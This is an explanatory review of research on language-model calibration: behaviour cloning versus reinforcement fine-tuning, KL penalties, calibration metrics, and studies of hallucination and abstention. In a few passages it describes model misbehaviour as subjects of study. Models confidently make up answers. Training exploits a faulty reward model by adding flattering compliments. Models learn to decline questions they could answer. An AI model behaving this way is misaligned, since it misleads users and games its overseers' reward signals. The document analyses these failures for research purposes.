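# Does reinforcement fine-tuning repair or damage the calibration of language models?

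## Behaviour cloning, reinforcement fine-tuning and what it means to be calibrated

A language model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a 2021 essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, argues that models which learn by imitating people end up with the wrong confidence, and that training with rewards pushes them towards the right one because an overconfident model gets less reward. The calibration curves in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) later seemed to show the reverse. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but clearly less well after the reward-based training that followed.

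Whether the two really conflict depends on what the reward measured and on what "confidence" refers to. Both need some background.

### Learning by imitation

Behaviour cloning is training a model to reproduce recorded behaviour. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) describe it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* as the simplest kind of imitation learning. The learner gets a log of what an expert did in each situation, without rewards, and learns to predict the expert's action from the situation.

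For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model to

maximise Σ log π(next token | all the text before it)

where π is the probability that the model assigns and the sum runs over every token in the training text. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so the model loses most on tokens that a person did write and that it had treated as nearly impossible.

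This is also the formula for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Foster and colleagues point out that the two objectives are equivalent, so pretraining is behaviour cloning on a very large scale, with every document serving as a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on written examples of good responses, keeps the same objective and changes the data. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write both stages as one loss, in which the prompt is empty for pretraining and contains an instruction for fine-tuning. Researchers also use the name "behaviour cloning" for fine-tuning. For example, *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) uses "behavioral cloning" to describe training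 a model on responses written by another language model.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) splits the expected loss under this objective into a part that depends only on the demonstrators and a part that measures how far the model's probabilities are from theirs. The second part is zero only when the two distributions match exactly, so a perfect learner would converge to the demonstrators' distribution. If seven writers in ten complete a sentence with "Canberra" and three with "Sydney", the best possible clone gives the two words 70% and 30%. This matters for calibration because those percentages are how often people write each word. They equal the chance of being right only where an answer is right about as often as people write it.

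### Training on rewards

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on its own outputs instead of giving it text to copy. A reward function assigns each output a number, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more probable. In preference tuning, the number usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In training on mathematics or factual questions, it is often a binary correctness reward, where a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

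Reinforcement fine-tuning is more similar to behaviour cloning than it looks. Song and colleagues show that with a binary reward, REINFORCE, the most basic reinforcement algorithm, amounts to maximising the likelihood of the model's own successful outputs, with extra weight on prompts where it already succeeds often. The model therefore imitates its own successes instead of a person's text.

Developers often add a brake. With p for the starting model and π for the model in training, the standard objective is to

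maximise (average reward of π's outputs) − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over π's outputs of log(π(y)/p(y)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π shifts towards outputs to which p gave low probability. An output whose probability rises from 5% to 50% contributes log 10, or about 2.3, each time it occurs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in practice, the training code estimates the penalty token by token, while the reward-model score usually arrives once, at the end. The textbook also explains that the penalty is needed because a reward model has errors, which a model that maximises the score alone may learn to exploit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the responses diverse.

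The coefficient β sets how much all this counts. Fan derives the exact optimum, which has the same form whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a checker:

π(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is the starting model with probability shifted towards outputs with higher reward. A large β leaves the starting model nearly unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward among those the starting model could produce. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

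Real algorithms only approximate this optimum, and many training runs on correctness rewards now omit the penalty. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* and called this common practice, as did Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They group a model's answers by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plot the share of correct answers in each group against the confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Among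 answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. For its predecessor GPT-3.5, 55% of answers with a similar probability were correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin, take the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence, weight it by the bin's share of all answers, and add up:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

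Suppose a model gives twenty answers, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%, and gets six right in each group.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.15, which some papers would print as 15. The whole error comes from the first group.

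The measured calibration error depends somewhat on the binning. Damani and colleagues use ten bins, while Yaldiz and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, a variant that some researchers call adaptive calibration error. Small differences between papers therefore mean little, and comparisons within one paper are safer.

### Three places to read confidence

A language model has no single dial marked "confidence", and experimenters read it in three ways.

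- Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the answer token itself, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test.
- Sampled confidence comes from putting the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree in meaning. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" together make up 14 samples out of 20, the confidence in Paris is 70%.
- Stated confidence is the number or phrase that the model writes when a prompt tells it to report how sure it is.

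One reason the three can differ is that many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain usually contains the conclusion by the time it ends, and the answer token only repeats it. The token's probability is therefore close to 1, even when the reasoning could just as easily have reached a different answer. If the model wrote twenty fresh chains, it might reach one answer twelve times and another eight times, giving the first answer a sampled confidence of 60% but a token probability of 99%.

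Stated confidence also differs because it is part of the text the model generates. Under behaviour cloning, a model learns which numbers people tend to write when they state their confidence, but those people were reporting their own accuracy, not the model's. A reward based only on the answer doesn't directly train the stated confidence, so it may drift or stay the same while the model's accuracy changes.

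The tilting formula shows how such a reward can change the probabilities themselves. For example, a model might face a batch of two-option questions that it cannot tell apart. Option A is right in 60% of them, and the starting model gives A 60% and B 40%, which is perfect calibration. A binary correctness reward gives A 0.6 on average and B 0.4. With β at 0.1, the optimum gives A about 92%. The share of sampled answers that are right rises from 52% to 58%, but the model now gives A 92% when A is still right only 60% of the time. With no penalty, A goes to 100%. This example assumes that the model answers immediately and cannot hedge. The result would be different if the reward also depended on a stated confidence or gave some credit for declining to answer.

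Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with a binary correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several paragraphs. They then compared two measures of the model's confidence. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and the probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, so both were about equally inflated. But the token probabilities tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones and the stated confidence did not, a difference that ECE barely reflects.

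### When a lower ECE means little

Another weakness of ECE is that it can fall simply because the model answers more questions correctly, which matters a good deal for any claim that training repaired calibration. A model that reports 99% confidence on every question and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0.49. If training raises its accuracy to 80% and it still reports 99% every time, its ECE falls to 0.19, even though its confidence is no more informative than before.

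On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found that training with the binary reward raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would also have an ECE of 0.37 at that accuracy.

To catch this, researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the HotpotQA experiment, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so it was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones before training and no better than chance afterwards. The same trained model's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC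 of 0.72.

AUROC, in turn, does not measure the level of confidence. Halving every number a model gives leaves its AUROC unchanged. The twenty invented answers above have an AUROC of 0.5 because the 90% group is no more accurate than the 60% group. Relabelling all of them "60%" would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.5. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in deciding which of its answers to trust. Yaldiz and colleagues check for this with a histogram of the confidence values. If nearly all the values are at one level, they treat the model as uncalibrated for practical purposes, whatever its ECE.

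### Proper scoring rules

ECE and AUROC describe a whole set of answers. A scoring rule grades one prediction at a time, which makes it usable as a training signal. It takes a stated probability q and an outcome a, equal to 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and returns a penalty. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when q equals the true probability of being right. The two best-known examples are

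Brier score: (a − q)²

Log score: −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

If an answer has probability p of being right and the stated probability is q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%, where lower is better. The absolute error |a − q|, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is not generally lowest on average at q = p. In the same example it averages 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so anyone graded by it does best to exaggerate.

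A better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration either, because the second term, p(1 − p), shrinks as answers become more reliably right or more reliably wrong, whatever the stated confidence. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the log penalty for complete certainty in a wrong answer is infinite. This difference matters when a reward includes a scoring rule.

The objective of behaviour cloning is a log score, applied to the next token across the whole vocabulary. It rewards honest probabilities about what a person would write next. A binary correctness reward is not a scoring rule for confidence, because it does not depend on the model's confidence, q. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 whether the model was guessing or certain. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) distinguishes training methods on this basis, classing pretraining and supervised fine-tuning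 as methods that use proper losses and DPO as one that does not.

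## The 2021 argument that imitation miscalibrates and reward corrects

Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that imitation miscalibrates a model because the person who gave the demonstrations may know more or less than the model does. A log of that person's work records when the person needed to ask a question, not when the model would need to.

### Copying how often a person asks

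Gao's main example is common sense. People know a great deal about everyday life and rarely ask about it, so a model that maximises the likelihood of their behaviour will generate such questions just as rarely. If the model has less of this knowledge than they do, it must act without facts they had.

The model fills this gap in a way that follows from a basic identity of probability. Let c be everything the model can see, h the fact that only the person knew, and a an action. The best prediction of the person's action is

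P(a | c) = Σ P(h | c) · P(a | c, h)

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. P(h | c) is the model's prior, meaning its estimate of the hidden fact from what it can see. P(a | c, h) is what the person does on knowing h. Sampling an action from the left-hand side gives the same results as a procedure with two steps: pick a value of h at random from the prior, then do what the person would do after observing that value.

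Suppose a receptionist directs visitors to one of two buildings and always knows which is right. For 60% of visitors it is the north building, and for the rest it is the south. A perfect imitator that doesn't know where each visitor is expected will send a random 60% north and 40% south, sounding as sure as the receptionist. It will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). It will also never ask visitors who they are there to see, because the receptionist never needed to ask.

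The clone's probabilities in this example are perfectly calibrated, but its behaviour is miscalibrated in Gao's sense because it acts on a coin toss as if it had checked. His argument is therefore consistent with the finding that some pretrained models give answer probabilities that match their accuracy.

In theory, a developer could prevent the problem by putting everything the person knew into the model's context. Gao considers this impractical, because so much of what people know in an ordinary exchange goes unspoken. He worries most that if the developer forgets something, the model will pick a value without giving any sign that information is missing.

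The reverse can happen when a model knows more than the person it imitates. The model will copy the person's questions, collect information it doesn't need, and then ignore it, so that its decision is as poor as the person's. Gao thinks this is less dangerous, though it wastes resources and makes the model look less capable than it is. One model could have both problems in different subjects.

The mismatch can occur even when the person and the model have the same information. Gao described a case where both see the same sums and can use a calculator for a small penalty. A model trained to imitate the person will use the calculator too rarely if it is worse than the person at mental arithmetic, and too often if it is better. He expected the problem to persist in models with superhuman abilities, because greater ability does not change the training objective. He cited the false statements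 that GPT-2 and GPT-3 often produced as evidence that the problem already occurred. These are consistent with his explanation, but models can make things up for other reasons, and he ran no experiment to distinguish between the possible causes.

### When a model's own guess becomes evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same situation in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) and found a second error, which comes after the guess. In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the records don't show where the prize is until the expert has opened a box.

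As a predictor, this model works well. It gives each box 50% before the expert moves. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and rightly, because the choice reveals what the expert knew. Then the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 at random, and if it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty. The true chance is 50%:

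P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½

The notation do(a) means that an outside intervention set the action a, so the action gives no evidence about its usual causes.

Ortega and colleagues describe sampling in the same two steps as Gao, but they do not count the guess itself as a mistake. Guessing this way is a known exploration method called Thompson sampling, and under broad conditions it converges to the expert's behaviour, provided that the model treats its own past actions as interventions. They illustrated this with a gambling task in which one of five arms pays out most often. A model that took its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs, and in one of those it chose that arm in 19 of 20 rounds. A model that treated its choices as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best arm in all three runs. Three short runs only illustrate how a model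 can get stuck on an early guess.

The same can happen in a conversation, where the text so far includes both the user's words and the model's. A model trained on human writing treats both as written by someone who had reasons for writing them. If it invents a date in its first sentence, it may continue as if someone had looked the date up. Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm where the context already reveals most of the hidden information.

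In their remedy, an expert watches the model act and shows at each step what the expert would have done, and the model learns to predict those actions without any reward. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, even if they contain every possible sequence of events, because the recorded actions still depend on information that the model lacks. But this remedy would not correct how often the model asks questions, because an expert who knows where the prize is has no reason to ask and so would never demonstrate asking.

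### Schulman's lecture on truthfulness

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led the development of ChatGPT, applied similar reasoning to factual questions in a public lecture at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Schulman, 2023). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that turns those facts into answers. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, an example with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report what it has stored. If the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, an example with the answer "Solo" teaches the model to produce a title whether or not it has one stored. The people who write the examples can't avoid this, because they don't know what is in the graph.

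Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gave a longer version of the argument and applied it to models that copy a stronger model's answers. Such a model will learn to make up answers to questions that only the stronger model could answer. It may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, which resembles Gao's reverse case.

Schulman therefore proposed using imitation to teach a model the phrases for admitting doubt or challenging a false premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to use them. In Goldberg's account, this works because the model has to produce its own answers. Most invented answers are wrong and score badly, so in the long run the model scores better by relying on its internal knowledge or abstaining.

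One reader of Goldberg's post objected by citing OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models fine-tuned on demonstrations hallucinated less than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning on human preferences. Another reader replied that the figure pooled several model sizes and that the difference held only for the largest. Either way, the experiment did not use the reward that Schulman's argument calls for. According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that a reward model trained on rankings gives no good signal of how much better or more correct an answer is, and that human approval depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

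### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Other readers of Goldberg's post questioned whether the graph is fixed. If fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, the model might just learn that the film is called *Solo*. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning on new facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, citing both Gao and Schulman as sources of the conjecture.

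They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set.

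The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already had. The unknown facts did little harm at first, but accuracy dropped as the model memorised them. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, test accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A linear model fitted the results well across all the mixtures. In that model, memorising a full training set of unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and learning a full set of known ones raised it by about 7.

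They also took a training set in which the model didn't know half the facts and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on ordinary labels. This was still imitation without any reward, but the researchers had first measured what the model knew and written the labels to match.

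Kang, Wallace and colleagues came closer to testing Gao's mechanism in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the right answers to unfamiliar training questions were split equally between B and C. The less familiar the subject of a new question was, the closer the model's probabilities came to 50% B and 50% C. Like the receptionist's clone, the model had learned to guess blindly on anything it did not recognise.

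Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, with the unfamiliar examples labeled "I don't know." The model then gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels at random, the model still said "I don't know," but how often it did so no longer depended on how unfamiliar the question was. This supports Schulman's point that teaching a model when to admit doubt is harder than teaching it how.

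Later work casts doubt on whether behaviour cloning caused the loss of accuracy. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the loss in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model memorised new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

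They then compared explanations by training the model on invented facts. Facts about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", damaged its knowledge of real places, but even a million facts about random strings of letters and digits did almost no damage. The names should not have mattered if the model was learning a general habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which new facts overwrite older ones that the model represents in a similar way.

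In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on synthetic biographies. When every fact of one kind, such as people's university subjects, was new to the model, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. They too found a cause inside the network, which was weaker attention to the person's name in the question. Including a few known facts late in training largely restored that attention.

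Interference makes these accuracy losses weaker evidence for Gao and Schulman. The losses also don't closely match Gao's argument, which predicts that a clone will guess where a better-informed person knew the answer, not that the clone will forget what it knew. The experiments with B-or-C answers and "I don't know" labels give stronger support, because the model's behaviour on unfamiliar questions followed the examples it had copied.

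### When a reward makes asking worthwhile

Gao then argues that an overconfident or underconfident agent gets less reward, so "reward is maximized when the model is calibrated". Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The model can also ask for help, which guarantees the right answer but reduces the reward by 0.2. If its own answer has probability p of being right, answering yields an average reward of p and asking yields 0.8, so it does best to ask whenever p is below 0.8.

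The human's habits no longer matter. In the table, the human follows the same rule, the clone copies the human, and the model in the last column maximises reward.

| Questions | Human's chance of being right | Model's chance of being right | Clone | Reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household facts | 95% | 50% | answers, earns 0.50 | asks, earns 0.80 |
| Mental arithmetic | 60% | 95% | asks, earns 0.80 | answers, earns 0.95 |
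| Film titles | 90% | 90% | answers, earns 0.90 | answers, earns 0.90 |

The reward corrects both errors that Gao described, asking too few questions about household facts and too many about arithmetic. If the model can no longer ask but the other rewards stay the same, it receives a binary correctness reward. That reward does not depend on confidence, so the model guesses every time.

Gao's argument therefore works only if the model can take some action that affects its reward and whose value depends on how confident the model is. He did not state this premise, but his examples satisfy it, because the agent can always ask a question or use a calculator.

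Kang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. When it also lost 3 points for abstaining, it guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining carried no penalty, it abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. Rewards for declining to answer can therefore have the same effect as a penalty for asking.

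Even with the premise in place, a single price teaches only a little calibration. At a cost of 0.2, the model has to know whether its chance is above or below 80%, and it gains nothing by telling 30% from 70%. A varying price demands more. Suppose the model must commit to a confidence q before it learns the cost, a random number between 0 and 1, and then asks whenever asking would pay more than q. Its average reward is

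½ + p²/2 − (q − p)²/2

which is highest when q equals p. The last term is half the part of the expected Brier score that depends on the stated confidence, so the random price works as a proper scoring rule.

In practice, reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Goldberg notes that if a model never says "I don't know", reward cannot reinforce that answer, and suggests teaching it the phrase by imitation first. Similarly, reward cannot reinforce asking questions in a model trained to imitate people who never asked any.

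### Gao's reservations about the reward

Gao cautioned that reinforcement learning is also risky, because a model may learn to exploit flaws in its reward. He expected that a model trained first by imitation and then fine-tuned on rewards could have the problems of either method, both or neither, depending on how far the second stage went.

A KL penalty usually limits that stage, and Gao objects that it penalises a calibration fix the same as any other change. Suppose a model asks for help on 1% of the household questions above, where answering earns an average reward of 0.5 and asking earns 0.8. With β at 0.1, the formula for the penalised optimum raises that share to about 17%. Asking every time would raise the average reward by about 0.3 but add a penalty of 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46.

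Suppose the model also opens 1% of its answers with a compliment, and a faulty reward model overrates those answers by 0.3. Under the same penalty, the compliments also rise to 17%. Lowering β to 0.02 raises the asking rate to nearly 100%, which is right for these questions, but it raises the compliment rate just as much.

This is why Gao doubted that adjusting the coefficient would be enough. He suggested looking for a different distance penalty, one that penalizes calibration fixes only slightly and any other change very heavily. He gave no formula. Writing one would require a way to tell a warranted question from any other sentence that training has made more common, which would in turn require an independent estimate of when the model is likely to be wrong.

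## Pretrained models whose answer frequencies match their accuracy

Pretrained models may already contain an estimate of when they are likely to be wrong. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to a repeated question, that answer is usually right, and if its answers vary, the most common one is less reliable. For many kinds of question, the frequency of an answer matches its accuracy closely enough to count as calibration. Pretraining is behaviour cloning with no reward for accuracy, so this looks like evidence against Gao's claim that imitation makes models miscalibrated.

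### Choosing between lettered options

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early large study from Anthropic, tested four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of the questions came from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. Each prompt listed the possible answers with letters, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each letter.

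The largest models were well calibrated in this format, even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for the models, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. Larger models also got more answers right, which can by itself lower the calibration error. But Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks.

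The format mattered a lot. Without a list of options, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability even though they are the same answer. Listing the options avoids this, and labeling them with letters reduces each answer to a single token.

Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell too, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. With "none of the above", a model has to judge whether any option is right, rather than only compare the options with each other. But the largest model was well calibrated on a similar task, judging whether a single proposed answer was true or false, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

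The model had more trouble judging answers it had written itself. The probability it gave to "true" was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples, but reasonably well calibrated when it did.

### Grouping free answers by meaning

People who use a language model rarely give it a list of possible answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a November 2025 paper by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, tested whether pretrained models are still calibrated when they write an answer rather than choose one.

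The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, drawing each token with the probability the model gave it. They grouped the responses by meaning. For trivia, a second language model reduced each response to a short answer and judged which answers were equivalent, so "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" were grouped together. For most of the mathematics, a program extracted the final answers and compared their text.

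The model's sampled confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is right. The measure does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other answers. Nakkiran and colleagues did not expect those probabilities to be accurate too, which would be a much stronger property.

They ran more than 650 experiments with models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets:

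- GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems written in words
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Each prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of reasoning.

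Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Qwen3-8B, for example, had a smoothed ECE of about 0.02 to 0.03 on the competition mathematics. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. In multiple-choice tests, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues, and later Zhu and colleagues in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found that calibration can improve with size. One possible reason is that small models may lack the separate skill of matching an answer to its letter.

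### Why predicting text could produce calibration

Pretraining scores a model only on its next-token predictions, not on whole answers. To explain why its answers are calibrated anyway, Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if they weren't, a simple correction would lower the model's training loss.

Suppose that on a certain group of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by about 0.64 and then rescale all its probabilities to add up to 1. Its confidence would fall to 60%. If all the other answers count as one alternative, its average log loss would fall as well:

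| Probability of the most common answer | Average log loss when it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|
| 70% | −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696 |
| 60% | −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673 |

The correction scales the probability of every wording of the answer by the same factor, so the rest of the loss doesn't change. The log loss of a model that stays at 70% is therefore easy to reduce, and training to reduce it should make the correction.

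Nakkiran and colleagues proved one part of this argument, that a model's most common answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. They also proved an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if no such correction would reduce its loss by much.

They assume, without proving it, that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement, which would include the corrections. They cite an earlier theorem that supports a simplified version of this assumption. The assumption is fairly weak, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor of text.

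The claim that the corrections are easy to learn is also unproved. A language model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean "Paris" less common, it must start adjusting its probabilities at the first token, before it has named any city. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small addition to the network could do this if it were given, at every point in the response, the probability that the response would give the most common answer. Their proof shows that a suitable network exists but not that training would produce it.

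If the argument is right, a pretrained model will be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how often it would give each answer. This prediction concerns only the model's own answers, so the model can be wrong about the facts and still be calibrated.

The researchers tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 models. For each model and answer style, they trained a small add-on to output immediately the final answers the model would have reached. Where the add-on predicted these well, the original model was also well calibrated. The add-ons did worst for models that reasoned before answering. These models had high calibration errors, as did the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The results support the proposed link, but they include only 15 data points from one model family and one dataset.

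Image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident, even though developers also train them with a log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference from language models to when training stops. Developers of classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy after the loss on new images has started to rise, while developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

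### Miscalibration as the slope of the loss

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a shorter derivation that treats the model as a probability distribution over whole statements. They take the set A of all statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Let m be the total probability that the model gives to these statements, and t their actual share of the text it is learning from. The miscalibration is

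δ = |m − t|

Now multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by a factor s, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. The average log loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − t log s + log(1 + (s − 1)m)

The term with t comes from changing the probability of text that belongs to A, and the last term comes from the rescaling. The slope at s = 1 is m − t, so its size equals the miscalibration. If the model gives A a probability of 70% when A's true share is 60%, the slope is 0.1, and lowering s slightly below 1 reduces the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 0.64, the same factor as in the example above.

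The equality is exact. Kalai and colleagues then argue that ordinary training should make δ small in any kind of model flexible enough to approximate the rescaling, because the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum. They do not prove that training reaches a minimum.

A small δ is also a much weaker property than a small ECE, because it checks the model at only one threshold. A model that gave every possible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything about the language. Still, the derivation shows why the log loss discourages the simplest kind of overconfidence.

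Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated pretrained model will get some facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to make up at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

### What changes after pretraining

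Both derivations depend on the log loss. A binary correctness reward instead favours giving the more likely answer every time, as the earlier two-option example showed. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore saw no reason to expect calibration in models trained on rewards or preferences, although their theory does not rule it out.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that many of the instruction-tuned models it tested were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. This comparison alone doesn't identify the cause, because developers often combine supervised fine-tuning with several kinds of reward. The abstract of the paper's November 2025 version attributed the miscalibration to "RL instruction-tuning". The abstract of the version for the ICLR 2026 conference refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures", which fits the evidence better.

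To separate the effects of the training stages, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. One was only pretrained, one had also had supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and one had then gone through DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Learning to follow instructions can't explain the difference, because the supervised version had learned that too.

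The comparison is less informative about Gao's remedy. DPO trains the model towards answers that someone preferred, and gives it no incentive to report its uncertainty or act on it. It also trains directly on existing preference pairs, whereas Gao was thinking of reinforcement learning.

Even models that had only been pretrained became underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics questions. Qwen3-8B's calibration error on the competition problems rose to about 0.20. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that reasoning could break calibration, because a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem.

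On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right, even though the other responses often disagreed with it. Suppose 30 of 50 reasoned responses reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The confidence is 60%, but the most common answer to questions like this is right almost every time. The model is therefore underconfident about the most common answer, although 60% is accurate for a single response. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the competition problems.

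### Calibrated guesses without any sign of doubt

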